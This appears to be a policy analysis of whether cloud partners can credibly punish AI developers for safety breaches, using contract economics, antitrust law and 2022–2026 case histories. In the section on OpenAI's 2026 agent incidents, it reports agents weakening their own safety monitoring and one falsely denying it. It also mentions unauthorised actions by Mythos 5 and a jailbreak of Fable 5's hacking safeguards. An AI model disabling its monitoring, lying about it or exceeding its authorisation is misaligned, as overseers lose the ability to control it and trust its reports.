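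A threat to withhold computing capacity would lose all its force only if there were a glut. Nadella told investors to expect "ups and downs", and the contracts are long enough to span a few of them. Microsoft would have some protection, because it has not yet bought most of the chips for the $250 billion of services that OpenAI ordered. Hood said that chips are the largest part of Microsoft's costs and that the company can slow its purchases if demand falls. A glut would therefore weaken a threat to cut off existing machines more than a threat to refuse new ones.

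### Whether Microsoft's licence would survive

OpenAI and Microsoft did not say in their April 2026 announcement what would end the licence before 2032, so nobody outside the companies can tell whether it would continue if Microsoft broke off the partnership.

Nadella's 2023 remark that Microsoft could carry on if OpenAI disappeared does not settle what a break would cost Microsoft. When lawyers asked him about it in May 2026, he said he had been trying to assure customers that they could count on Microsoft, according to The American Bazaar. He was also describing an older contract and a collapse that Microsoft had not caused. In the same testimony, he distinguished rights to OpenAI's intellectual property from control of the company (Waters, 2026, *Nadella's Courtroom Defense Highlights Microsoft's Deep Stake in OpenAI Amid Musk Lawsuit*). A right to use the models would not entitle Microsoft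 to break its other promises.

Whether OpenAI could end Microsoft's licence probably depends on how Microsoft leaves. If Microsoft only declined new orders that it had no duty to accept, OpenAI would have little ground for ending the licence. If it shut down machines it had promised to supply, OpenAI could argue that a company in serious breach cannot keep the benefits of the deal. Microsoft might reply that the licence is separate from the supply contract and that it had paid for the licence with its investment. A court could take years to decide, and OpenAI might meanwhile refuse to hand over new models.

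Losing access to new models would hurt Microsoft less than it would have in 2023. Nadella told investors in July that Microsoft had separated its products from any one family of models, so that "every model is substitutable". According to AlphaSense, Microsoft wants its own MAI models to come close to the leading models within three to six months of those models' release. But The Next Web reported that around the time of the July results, an executive told Microsoft staff to use OpenAI's model by default, so OpenAI's models apparently still had an advantage for some of the staff's work.

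Since April, Microsoft has paid OpenAI no share of what it earns from OpenAI's models. If it broke off with OpenAI, it would have to pay Anthropic for extra use of Claude, and it would lose some sales to customers who buy OpenAI's models through Azure. Azure's sales of those models were worth $1.5 billion in 2025, according to a report by The Information cited in Nayar (2026), *Microsoft's OpenAI Bet Pays Off With $30B Revenue Windfall In Two Years*. The assumed $2 billion and $10 billion are rough guesses at these costs.

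Hiring OpenAI's people would be a far more expensive way for Microsoft to replace the company. In November 2023, Microsoft estimated that absorbing them would cost about $25 billion, enough to match their pay and the shares OpenAI had promised them, according to court documents that GeekWire examined. OpenAI's shares have risen greatly in value since.

### Amazon and Anthropic

A 10 percent fall in Anthropic's value would cost Amazon about $31 billion, while Anthropic's minimum payments to Amazon average $11 billion a year. As before, the assumption is that Amazon loses 80 cents of profit on each dollar of unsold computing. A further assumption is that it loses $5 billion a year in marketplace fees and spends $1 billion replacing Claude in its products.

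| Share of freed capacity rented to others | Lost computing profit | Total cost to Amazon | Part due to the stake |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | $8.8 billion | $45.8 billion | 68% |
| 50% | $4.4 billion | $41.4 billion | 75% |
| 90% | $0.9 billion | $37.9 billion | 82% |

Resale changes Amazon's total by less than $8 billion. Trainium chips are harder to rent out than Nvidia's, but OpenAI, at least, is a likely customer. It plans to use 2 gigawatts of Trainium capacity, according to Directions on Microsoft, which is two-fifths of the maximum Anthropic secured in April. However, OpenAI may already have a claim on new chips and so have little need for the ones Anthropic uses.

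A fall in Anthropic's value could also quickly reduce Amazon's reported profit. In the second quarter of 2026, Amazon marked up its Anthropic shares by about $50.5 billion after a funding round raised their price, according to AllMind's *Anthropic IPO Preview* (2026). Microsoft accounts for OpenAI in a way that mostly keeps such changes out of its reported profit.

Amazon's threat to punish Anthropic can be credible even if its stake is very large. Suppose that dropping Anthropic would certainly lower Anthropic's value by 10 percent, while a serious incident would halve it. Counting only the shares, Amazon should drop Anthropic if doing so reduces the chance of the incident by more than 20 percentage points, because 20 percent of 50 percent is 10 percent. This threshold is the same whether the stake is worth $3 billion or $300 billion. As the stake grows, rent and fees matter less, and the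 choice depends more on whether punishment would raise Anthropic's long-term value. For most breaches, a reduction of 20 points is implausible, but if a mild sanction lowered Anthropic's value by only half a percent, a reduction of just over one point would be enough.

### What the developer would lose

For a developer, the most urgent problem is losing computing capacity. Anthropic has already experienced a milder shortage. Amodei told a conference in May that the company had planned for tenfold growth, but its revenue and usage grew at an annualized rate of 80-fold in the first quarter. It had to limit how much customers could use Claude, which frustrated them.

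A developer that loses computing capacity can choose which work to cut. Anthropic used nearly three-quarters of its computing to develop models in the first half of 2026. If it lost a quarter of its machines, it could in principle keep serving every customer by cutting development by about a third. The main effect would be a delay to its next model, which is serious for a company whose closest competitors are a few months away. Anthropic might also cut safety research and testing, so if a partner removed machines because Anthropic had skipped a safety test, that could make the next test less likely to happen.

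#### Lost marketplace sales

The marketplaces handled about 40 percent of Anthropic's revenue of roughly $17 billion in the third quarter, or $6.8 billion. Suppose half of that went through Amazon, and half of those customers had not found another way to buy Claude three months after Amazon stopped selling it. Anthropic would lose $1.7 billion of sales in the quarter, or a tenth of its revenue. Its profit would fall by less, because it would no longer pay Amazon's fee or the cost of serving those customers. *What enterprises can learn from Anthropic's IPO prospectus about vendor dependency* (McEachran, 2026) reports that Anthropic's five largest customers bring in about a quarter of its revenue. Companies of that size could probably arrange a direct contract quickly.

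Anthropic has survived a worse interruption to its newest products. On June 12, 2026, the US government ordered it to stop foreign nationals from using two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic disabled both for all customers until June 30, as AllMind recounted. Its revenue still rose 47 percent in the following quarter. But customers knew Anthropic wanted to restore the models, and had less reason to leave for good than they would if a partner accused it of a safety breach.

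#### Moving to another cloud or chip

Money cannot shorten every part of a move. The time depends on whether another supplier has room and whether its chips can run the developer's software:

| The move | What has happened before | Time |
|---|---|---|
| To empty machines with familiar chips | Anthropic's move into SpaceX's Colossus 1 in 2026 | About a month for delivery |
| From one main cloud to another | OpenAI's move to Azure, agreed in July 2019 | Apparently still under way after 17 months |
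| To data centres that do not exist yet | New construction for AI developers | Usually years |

OpenAI changed clouds easily when it was small. In 2016, its contract for Amazon's cloud was due for renewal in September, and by November it had announced Azure as its main cloud. A year later, Microsoft balked at the cost of computers for an AI system that played the video game Dota 2, so OpenAI used Google for the project, according to GeekWire. The 2016 deal with Microsoft gave OpenAI $50 million of computing over three years. At the pace assumed above, OpenAI now uses that much of Microsoft's computing in about 14 hours.

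There is little public evidence on how long it takes to rewrite a frontier model's software for a different chip. Anthropic has a head start because it already uses several kinds. OpenAI is becoming more flexible as it adopts Trainium. But Microsoft told investors in July that some OpenAI models also run on Microsoft's own chip, Maia 200, and any work OpenAI has done to tune a model for Maia would be of little use on another cloud.

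If a cloud partner resold the capacity a developer had left, the buyer could free up other machines for the developer to rent. For example, if Anthropic took over the capacity OpenAI had used at Microsoft, it might give up short-term capacity elsewhere, which OpenAI could then rent. But if many other companies were waiting for capacity, OpenAI would have to outbid them, and it would still need time to move.

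### Credibility and force

A threat restrains a developer if its expected loss, the chance of a break times the damage, exceeds what it would gain from the breach. Adding partners tends to raise the chance and reduce the damage, as these invented figures show:

| Number of equal partners | Developer's loss if one leaves | Chance that it would leave after a breach | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
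| 1 | $200 billion | 1% | $2.0 billion |
| 2 | $60 billion | 5% | $3.0 billion |
| 4 | $10 billion | 15% | $1.5 billion |

If the developer has one partner, a break might destroy it, but the partner would lose so much by leaving that the developer hardly believes the threat. With four partners, the developer can believe that one would leave because each has less to lose, but it could replace much of what it lost. If the breach was worth $2.5 billion to the developer, only the threat in the middle row would stop it. With other figures, the threat could be strongest with one partner or with ten.

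Owning shares in a developer makes a partner's harsher threats even less credible, because the partner bears part of the damage. Microsoft owns about a quarter of OpenAI, so it loses about 25 cents for every dollar by which a punishment lowers OpenAI's value. Amazon's position is similar if one includes the shares its notes can convert into. Either company can reduce this loss by choosing a milder punishment, but then the developer has less to fear. Microsoft also owns shares in Anthropic, on which it recorded a $3.2 billion gain in the June quarter. Those shares might rise if OpenAI did badly, but the holding is far too small to make up for a large loss on OpenAI.

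A shortage of computing power strengthens a partner's threat to break off, because the partner can rent the freed machines to someone else and the developer struggles to replace them. In a glut, the machines would sit idle and the developer could move easily. Considering computing alone, the partners' threats were therefore probably near their strongest in 2026, even though the developers had more partners than before.

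### Acting together

If Amazon, Google and Microsoft all dropped Anthropic at once, together they would have much of the leverage that a single partner once had. Each would also lose fewer customers to the others, since Amazon's customers, for example, could not keep using Claude by moving to Google's cloud. But Anthropic would suffer more than if only one of them left, and the Anthropic shares that all three own would lose more value. SpaceX would also have to take part, because otherwise Anthropic could try to rent more machines from it.

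Such an agreement would risk violating the Sherman Act, the main US competition statute, which prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. When competitors agree not to deal with a company, lawyers call it a group boycott. Courts have condemned some boycotts outright and judged others by weighing their benefits against the harm to competition. Because the three cloud companies also build their own models, Anthropic could argue that they were using safety as an excuse to remove a rival.

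A sincere safety motive might not protect the cloud companies under antitrust law. In 1978, the US Supreme Court rejected an engineering society's argument that its ban on competitive bidding was justified because price competition would lead to poor engineering and endanger the public. The cloud companies' case would differ, since they would be responding to a broken promise rather than objecting to competition in general, but few company lawyers would want to rely on that difference with contracts worth hundreds of billions of dollars at stake.

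Each company can decide on its own to stop dealing with a developer, subject to its contracts. If Amazon suspended a model and explained why, Google might do the same for its own reasons, and that would not violate antitrust law unless the two had agreed to it. But Amazon could not ask Google beforehand to promise to do the same, so it would risk losing customers to a competitor that kept offering the model. An independent auditor could reduce that risk by publishing the same finding to everyone at once. Each partner could then act under its own contract without consulting the others, though identical clauses drafted together would look much like an agreement. A law requiring every supplier to suspend service after such a finding would remove most of the antitrust risk.

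## What partners have done when a developer's conduct was in question

In the autumn of 2026, OpenAI was still buying computing power from Microsoft, and Anthropic from Amazon, Google and Microsoft. None of these partners had permanently cut off either developer, though both developers had been through several scares. But the partners sometimes intervened. In November 2023, Microsoft helped reverse a decision by OpenAI's board. In June 2026, Amazon told the US government about a flaw in one of Anthropic's models, and the government forced the model off the market.

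### The Bing test in India, 2022

In the earliest case, the partner, Microsoft, rather than the developer, reportedly skipped a safety check. The joint Deployment Safety Board's procedures dated from 2021, and Microsoft later named GPT-4 among the models the board had reviewed.

In 2022, Microsoft quietly tested a new version of its Bing search engine on users in India. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who left OpenAI in 2024, told The New York Times that some OpenAI employees believed the new Bing contained GPT-4, which OpenAI had not yet released. He had heard that Microsoft did not get the safety board's approval first. By his account, the board found out about the test through reports that Bing was acting strangely towards users, and then did nothing to stop Microsoft from launching the new Bing more widely.

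Semafor noted that Microsoft did not at first disclose the Indian tests. Microsoft spokesman Frank Shaw said the tests had not used any OpenAI model, but Microsoft later confirmed that they had used GPT-4, according to Madhyamam Online's *India was first GPT-4 test market without users knowing, report claims*. OpenAI had reportedly advised against the tests. It also warned Microsoft about the risks of putting a chatbot based on the unreleased model into Bing, according to a Wall Street Journal report summarised in Business Standard's *Microsoft rushed Bing AI co-pilot despite warnings from OpenAI*.

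Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, did not tell the company's board about the test either, according to *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, a summary of reporting by the journalist Keach Hagey. Altman also told the directors that the joint safety committee had approved three changes to GPT-4, when it had approved only one.

OpenAI had good reason to avoid a quarrel with Microsoft, its only cloud supplier and main investor. Microsoft seems to have got what it wanted without making threats, as one would expect if OpenAI was the more dependent of the two.

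The case partly supports the view that partners hurry developers, because Microsoft wanted the product sooner than the joint review allowed. It gives less support to the claim that partners punish caution. Microsoft ignored OpenAI's advice, but there is no evidence that it penalised OpenAI for giving it.

### The dismissal of Sam Altman, November 2023

On November 17, 2023, OpenAI's board dismissed Altman, saying only that he had not been consistently candid with it. Directors later cited a "consistent pattern of lying" and concerns about safety procedures, according to *Microsoft CEO Testifies in Oakland Trial, Defends Partnership with OpenAI* (Luciano-Adams, 2026).

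Microsoft knew very little of this at the time. Nadella testified in May 2026 that he had no warning of the dismissal and could not get clear answers from the directors afterwards. He told the court it was "amateur city, as far as I was concerned", according to Courthouse News' *Microsoft CEO calls OpenAI ‘amateur city’ in Musk-Altman feud*.

Microsoft responded within days:

- On November 17, Nadella (2023), in *A statement from Microsoft Chairman and CEO Satya Nadella*, wrote that Microsoft had a long-term agreement with OpenAI and remained committed to it and to Mira Murati, the interim chief executive.
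- On November 18, Microsoft's lawyers drew up papers for a new company that could house OpenAI's departing staff.
- On November 19, Nadella announced that Altman and Greg Brockman, another of OpenAI's founders, would lead a new AI research team at Microsoft. He repeated that Microsoft was committed to OpenAI.
- On November 21, OpenAI agreed to take Altman back under a changed board. Nadella called the changes a first essential step towards better governance.

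Microsoft's job offer was open to anyone at OpenAI who wanted to leave. *Microsoft CEO Defends Role In OpenAI's Rehiring Of Altman* (Atkins, 2026) reports that Nadella acknowledged offering up to $29 billion to bring Altman and others to Microsoft, but denied demanding that the board reinstate Altman. Nadella testified that he had wanted to stop employees from joining Google or Elon Musk's AI company, or starting their own companies.

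Most of OpenAI's employees threatened to leave unless Altman returned. Many were about to sell valuable shares in the company, so leaving would normally have cost them a lot of money. Microsoft's offer greatly reduced that cost, which made their threat credible. Helen Toner, a director who had voted to dismiss Altman, testified that the offer "changed the calculus" and greatly strengthened his bargaining position.

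Microsoft could do this without withholding computing power, ending its sales of OpenAI's models or refusing it money. Hiring a developer's staff also puts pressure on it, and supply contracts are unlikely to prevent that. One investor, the venture capital firm Thrive Capital, did use money to apply pressure. It had been about to buy employees' shares at a price that valued OpenAI at $86 billion, but it put the purchase on hold and suggested that it would go ahead only if Altman came back.

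Microsoft also had a say in who replaced the directors. GeekWire reported that Nadella opposed two candidates, the former Google Cloud chief executive Diane Greene and the investor Bing Gordon, because of their ties to Microsoft's competitors. He said that Altman and others at OpenAI had asked for his views and that the board could have ignored them. He mostly suggested general business leaders, and testified that "I didn't think the challenge was safety."

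These details came out because Musk had sued OpenAI and Microsoft, accusing Microsoft of helping OpenAI betray its charitable purpose. The jury found that Musk had sued too late, and the court also dismissed the claim against Microsoft, according to Fortune (2026). The case therefore did not settle whether Microsoft had acted improperly.

A partner can evidently help reverse a developer's most serious internal decision in less than a week. People cite the episode as evidence that partners would favor speed over safety, because the directors Microsoft opposed had safety among their reasons. But the board was not holding back a model at the time, and it did not explain its decision to Microsoft. Nadella may simply have seen a supplier about to collapse. He had described Microsoft as taking a "massive dependency" on OpenAI, and in 2023 Microsoft had no comparable model of its own.

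OpenAI also had no safety framework until a month later, when it published the first version of its Preparedness Framework, so the episode can't show how Microsoft would respond if OpenAI breached one. Microsoft would be in a more awkward position if a future board dismissed a chief executive for breaking a written promise and said so on the first day.

### Amazon's report on Fable 5, June 2026

Amazon's handling of Fable 5 is the clearest example of a partner acting on a safety concern. Anthropic had repeatedly said that its Mythos models were too good at hacking for general release. On June 9, 2026, it launched Fable 5, a version of Mythos with safeguards meant to prevent its use for hacking.

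Amazon's researchers tested Fable 5 after its launch and found a jailbreak, a way to get a model to give answers that its safeguards should block. They thought the answers could help someone carry out a cyberattack. Amazon promptly told Anthropic, according to *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026).

On June 11, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the flaw to White House officials during a call about something else. They encouraged him to tell Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, and he did that day. Jassy added that he was worried about the hacking abilities of all the leading models, including those from other developers. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) describes a more deliberate approach, in which Amazon called officials that night to share a report on the flaw. At least five other companies also contacted senior officials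 that evening or the next morning.

The government issued its ban on foreign users on June 12, after giving Anthropic 90 minutes to take down Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality, so it took both models offline for everyone by about 10 p.m.

#### Whether Anthropic had committed a safety breach

The flaw was not clearly a safety breach. Anthropic had told the government several times that it would release Fable 5, and the government had not objected. Anthropic called the jailbreak narrow and said that other companies' models could produce the same information. Anthropic showed Amazon's report to Katie Moussouris, a security executive, who said the researchers had asked the kind of questions that defenders of a computer system would ask. Dozens of security executives signed a letter making a similar point, according to *Anthropic’s IPO pitch has a new problem*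 (Roytburg, 2026).

A person familiar with the government's thinking complained to Axios that Anthropic had dismissed the problem as isolated. The person said the government would not have stepped in if Anthropic had moved to fix the flaw or pause access.

#### What Amazon risked

A partner can report a problem with a developer's product even when it has a large financial stake in that developer, as Amazon did with Anthropic. Two days after Anthropic launched its newest product, Amazon reported a flaw in it to a government that was already in a bitter dispute with Anthropic. Amazon was one of Anthropic's largest shareholders, and Anthropic had accounted for more than half of Amazon's record profit in the previous quarter, according to Roytburg.

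Herrera and Nolan found it unclear whether Jassy foresaw the export controls, though he almost certainly knew of the tension between Anthropic and the administration. They also cited a Washington Post report that the National Security Agency had been pushing for emergency export controls before the launch. Amazon's report may have given officials an opportunity to impose controls they already wanted.

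Amazon's motives are also open to question. It sells competing models, and the cloud analyst David Linthicum told Roytburg that Amazon would "view Anthropic as the enemy in many cases". Another analyst, Dion Hinchcliffe, thought a stumble by the leading developer did not hurt Amazon much, because Amazon's own models were behind. The innocent explanation is that the researchers were alarmed by what they found, which fits better with the fact that Amazon told Anthropic first. Amazon said only that governments often ask for its advice on security risks and that it keeps such discussions private.

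#### Reporting a developer instead of dropping it

Hirschman counted an appeal to a higher authority as a form of voice, and for a cloud company it has advantages over exit. Amazon did not have to stop any service it had promised Anthropic. The government's order made Fable 5 unavailable everywhere, so Amazon also did not lose customers to Google or Microsoft, as it might have if it had taken the model off Bedrock on its own.

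Detecting a problem was also easier than one might expect given the limits on what a cloud company can see. Amazon's researchers found one within days by using the finished model, without needing to look at Anthropic's code or data.

The disadvantage is that the partner loses control of the penalty. A cloud company that delays a launch can end the delay once the developer fixes the problem, but Amazon could not lift the export controls. Amazon stepped back from the talks between Anthropic and the government, which reached an impasse within days. The government reportedly wanted safeguards that nobody could bypass, and many security experts say no developer knows how to build them.

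A partner could make a fairly credible threat to tell the government if a developer doesn't fix a problem, since doing so would hurt the partner much less than dropping the developer. Neither Herrera and Nolan nor Axios reports that Amazon made such a threat. Developers now know that a partner might go to the government without warning, which could make them more careful. It could also make them less willing to show partners a new model before launch, and then partners would find flaws later.

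The partnership survived. An Amazon engineer said employees joked that their company had "snitched" on Anthropic, but Anthropic's November prospectus still listed its long-term spending commitment to Amazon, and its sales kept growing. So the episode probably did Amazon little harm, although Jassy could not have counted on that in June.

### OpenAI's agent incidents, 2026

OpenAI's agents caused several incidents in the same year. In June, one breached an Australian Medicare data portal, and the Australian government did not hear of it until September, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). In October, OpenAI described two cases in which agents had taken routine instructions as permission to weaken its safety monitoring. One agent then falsely denied doing so, according to ABC News's *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own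 monitoring* (2026).

Whether these were safety breaches depends on what OpenAI had promised about monitoring its agents and reporting incidents, not on the harm alone. The weakened monitoring is the more worrying of the two for a partner, because a developer that cannot reliably monitor its own agents may be unable to tell anyone when it has broken a promise.

Microsoft kept supplying OpenAI on a very large scale. In October, after the Australian government had learned of the Medicare breach, Microsoft added a newer OpenAI model to Copilot. Microsoft could have done both while privately demanding better monitoring, so neither shows whether it raised the matter.

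Anthropic kept its partners' support in similar circumstances. Google and Microsoft bought more of its shares in November, less than four months after the reports about Mythos 5's unauthorised actions. Anthropic had paused some training in response, which may have satisfied them.

### The Pentagon's designation of Anthropic, 2026

During the Department of War's dispute with Anthropic, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced on February 27, 2026, that the department would label the company a supply-chain risk. The department formally notified Anthropic on March 4. Amazon, Google and Microsoft all sell to the US government, so each had to decide how much of its Claude business to give up.

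Microsoft, Google and Amazon kept Claude available for everything except the Department of War's work. Microsoft went first, announcing on March 5 that its lawyers had concluded Claude could stay available to all customers "other than the Department of War" through Microsoft 365, GitHub and its AI Foundry, according to a CNN report carried by KQ2. *Tech giants say Anthropic tools will remain available for nondefense work* (2026) reported that Google and Amazon took much the same position the next day.

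Google kept Claude on Vertex AI, its marketplace for models. Amazon kept it on Bedrock and in GovCloud, the part of its cloud for US government work, according to The Decoder's *Despite Pentagon ban, Google, AWS, and Microsoft stick with Anthropic's AI models*. Amazon also helped customers move their work for the Pentagon to other models on its cloud, which meant it could keep at least some of the income from those customers.

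The designation's scope was unclear. Fortune (2026) reported in March that Amodei said the department's notice covered only the use of Claude as a direct part of military contracts. The cloud companies also read it narrowly. A more cautious company might have stopped selling Claude to every defence contractor, or to every federal agency, until a court settled the question.

The partners also put more money into Anthropic. Google and Amazon made new investments that spring, and the November share purchases came two months after an appeals court upheld the designation, as Nolan reported.

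All this is good evidence that the three companies did not want to drop Anthropic, even when one of the world's largest customers had done so. It is much weaker evidence of how they would respond to a safety breach, because the department objected to limits Anthropic had placed on the use of its models, and nobody had accused Anthropic of breaking its safety framework. A partner that stays with a developer in a dispute over military use might still act if the developer's model endangered the partner's own customers.

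The cloud companies found a way to keep both the government and the developer as customers. The episode therefore also counts against the idea that cloud companies would turn on a cautious developer to keep the government's business, though keeping both might have been harder if the government had demanded a complete break.

### How large platforms treated other customers

Cloud and app store operators have cut off other customers, sometimes very quickly. The three best-known recent cases differ in how much the customer mattered to the platform.

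#### Amazon and Parler

Parler was a small social network popular with supporters of Donald Trump. On January 9, 2021, three days after the attack on the US Capitol, Amazon told Parler that AWS would suspend its service the following night. Over several weeks, Amazon had sent Parler examples of posts encouraging violence, and it did not believe that Parler could remove such posts effectively. Google and Apple removed Parler's app from their stores the same weekend.

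Parler sued, arguing among other things that its contract entitled it to 30 days' notice. On January 21, a federal judge refused to order Amazon to restore the service. Amazon had relied on clauses that allowed it to act at once against a customer that broke its terms, and Parler had not denied breaking those terms. Parler was offline for about five weeks before it found another host.

AWS had sales of about $45 billion in 2020, so losing Parler hardly affected it. Keeping Parler might have hurt AWS more, since Amazon's employees and the public were angry about the attack on the Capitol. In the terms used earlier, dropping Parler avoided a large harm and had almost no downside for AWS.

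#### Microsoft and an Israeli military unit

In August 2025, The Guardian and two Israeli publications reported that Unit 8200, an Israeli military intelligence unit, was storing recordings of a vast number of Palestinians' phone calls on Microsoft's Azure cloud. The company's terms forbid mass surveillance of civilians. An earlier review had found no evidence that Israel's defence ministry had broken those terms, but Microsoft ordered another. On September 25, it announced that it had disabled some of the unit's cloud storage and AI services.

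Microsoft did this using its own business records, which supported parts of the press reports. It did not read the customer's data. A cloud company can therefore enforce its terms and still keep its promise of privacy, if someone else first tells it where to look. Months of employee protests against the contracts added to the pressure.

Microsoft cut off only some of its services to the ministry and went on providing others, including cybersecurity. The unit had reportedly moved the recordings elsewhere within days of the first press report, so the cutoff may have helped Microsoft's reputation more than it hindered the surveillance.

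#### Apple, Google and Grok

In January 2026, three US senators asked Apple and Google to remove Grok and the social network X from their app stores. Grok had been producing sexualised images of real women and children at users' request. Both stores prohibit such material but kept the apps. X restricted the image tool after governments in several countries objected.

Apple and Google offered many other chatbots and would have lost only some commissions by removing Grok, so lost sales can't have been the main reason to keep it. Removing X would have been a bigger step, since it has hundreds of millions of users and a powerful owner. xAI, which made Grok, was already suing Apple, claiming that Apple favoured ChatGPT in its app store. Removing Grok would have given xAI another argument. Amazon or Google could face a similar claim if it suspended a model that competed with its own.

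#### Size and replaceability

| Case | Value of the customer to the platform | Could the platform replace it? | What the platform did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon and Parler, 2021 | Tiny | Easily | Suspended all service at about a day's notice |
| Microsoft and the Israeli unit, 2025 | Small, but part of a larger customer | Easily | Disabled some services and kept the ministry's other business |
| Apple, Google and Grok, 2026 | Small for Grok, larger for X | Easily for Grok, less so for X | Kept the apps |
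| Amazon and Anthropic, 2026 | More than half of one quarter's profit, largely from a gain on its shares | It could probably rent out the machines again, but not easily replace Claude | Reported the flaw and kept Anthropic as a customer |

The platforms acted most harshly against the customer that mattered least to them, as the lock-in view predicts. But four cases are far too few to establish a pattern, and the Grok case shows that a platform may also leave a small customer alone.

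The contracts may explain the partners' conduct as much as the customers' size does. Parler and the Israeli unit had each violated their cloud provider's terms, so Amazon and Microsoft could enforce an existing rule. No known term in the partners' contracts with developers makes a developer's safety framework binding in the same way. If Amazon had a clear contractual right to suspend an untested Claude model, it might be more willing to act than its record with Anthropic suggests, though it would still have far more to lose than it did with Parler.

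### Pressure that leaves no public trace

Partners may discipline developers mostly in private. A cloud company worried about a model can call the developer's chief executive, ask for another test and hold back a new order until it gets one. Neither company would gain by announcing this, because the developer would look careless and the partner would alarm its own customers.

The known cases suggest that much of what happens between developers and their partners stays private. The Indian test became widely known about two years later, because a former employee spoke to reporters. Nadella's views on OpenAI's directors came out through a lawsuit. Amazon's warning to Anthropic might have stayed secret if Jassy had not also told the government, which then acted in public.

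How much one should infer from silence depends on how often such things leak. Suppose that a private threat has a one in five chance of becoming public within a year or two. If partners had made five such threats, the chance that none had leaked would be:

0.8⁵ = 33 percent

If partners had privately made five threats, each with an independent one in five chance of leaking, there would be about a one in three chance that outsiders heard of none of them. Hearing nothing is therefore about three times as likely if partners made no threats as if they made five. This is a fairly weak reason to doubt that private threats are common. If each threat had only a one in twenty chance of leaking, outsiders could infer almost nothing from not hearing of any.

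Severe sanctions are much harder to hide than mild ones. Customers would notice if Claude disappeared from Bedrock, and companies would have to tell investors if a large supply contract ended. The lack of public reports is therefore strong evidence that no partner has dropped a developer, but only weak evidence that none has delayed a launch or held back an order.

Private pressure can also work for or against safety. From what has become public about its dealings with OpenAI in 2022 and 2023, Microsoft wanted a product quickly and then wanted its supplier to survive. Amazon is known to have reported a security flaw. There is no good reason to assume that the conversations still hidden were mostly about safety.

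Secrecy also limits how much a punishment can achieve. Schelling argued that a punishment that hurts the punisher can still benefit them later, but this depends on other people seeing the punishment. If Microsoft privately withheld capacity from OpenAI until it fixed its monitoring, OpenAI would learn to take Microsoft seriously, but Anthropic would not. A partner that wanted to influence several developers would have to tell them what it had done, and each additional person who knew would make a leak more likely.
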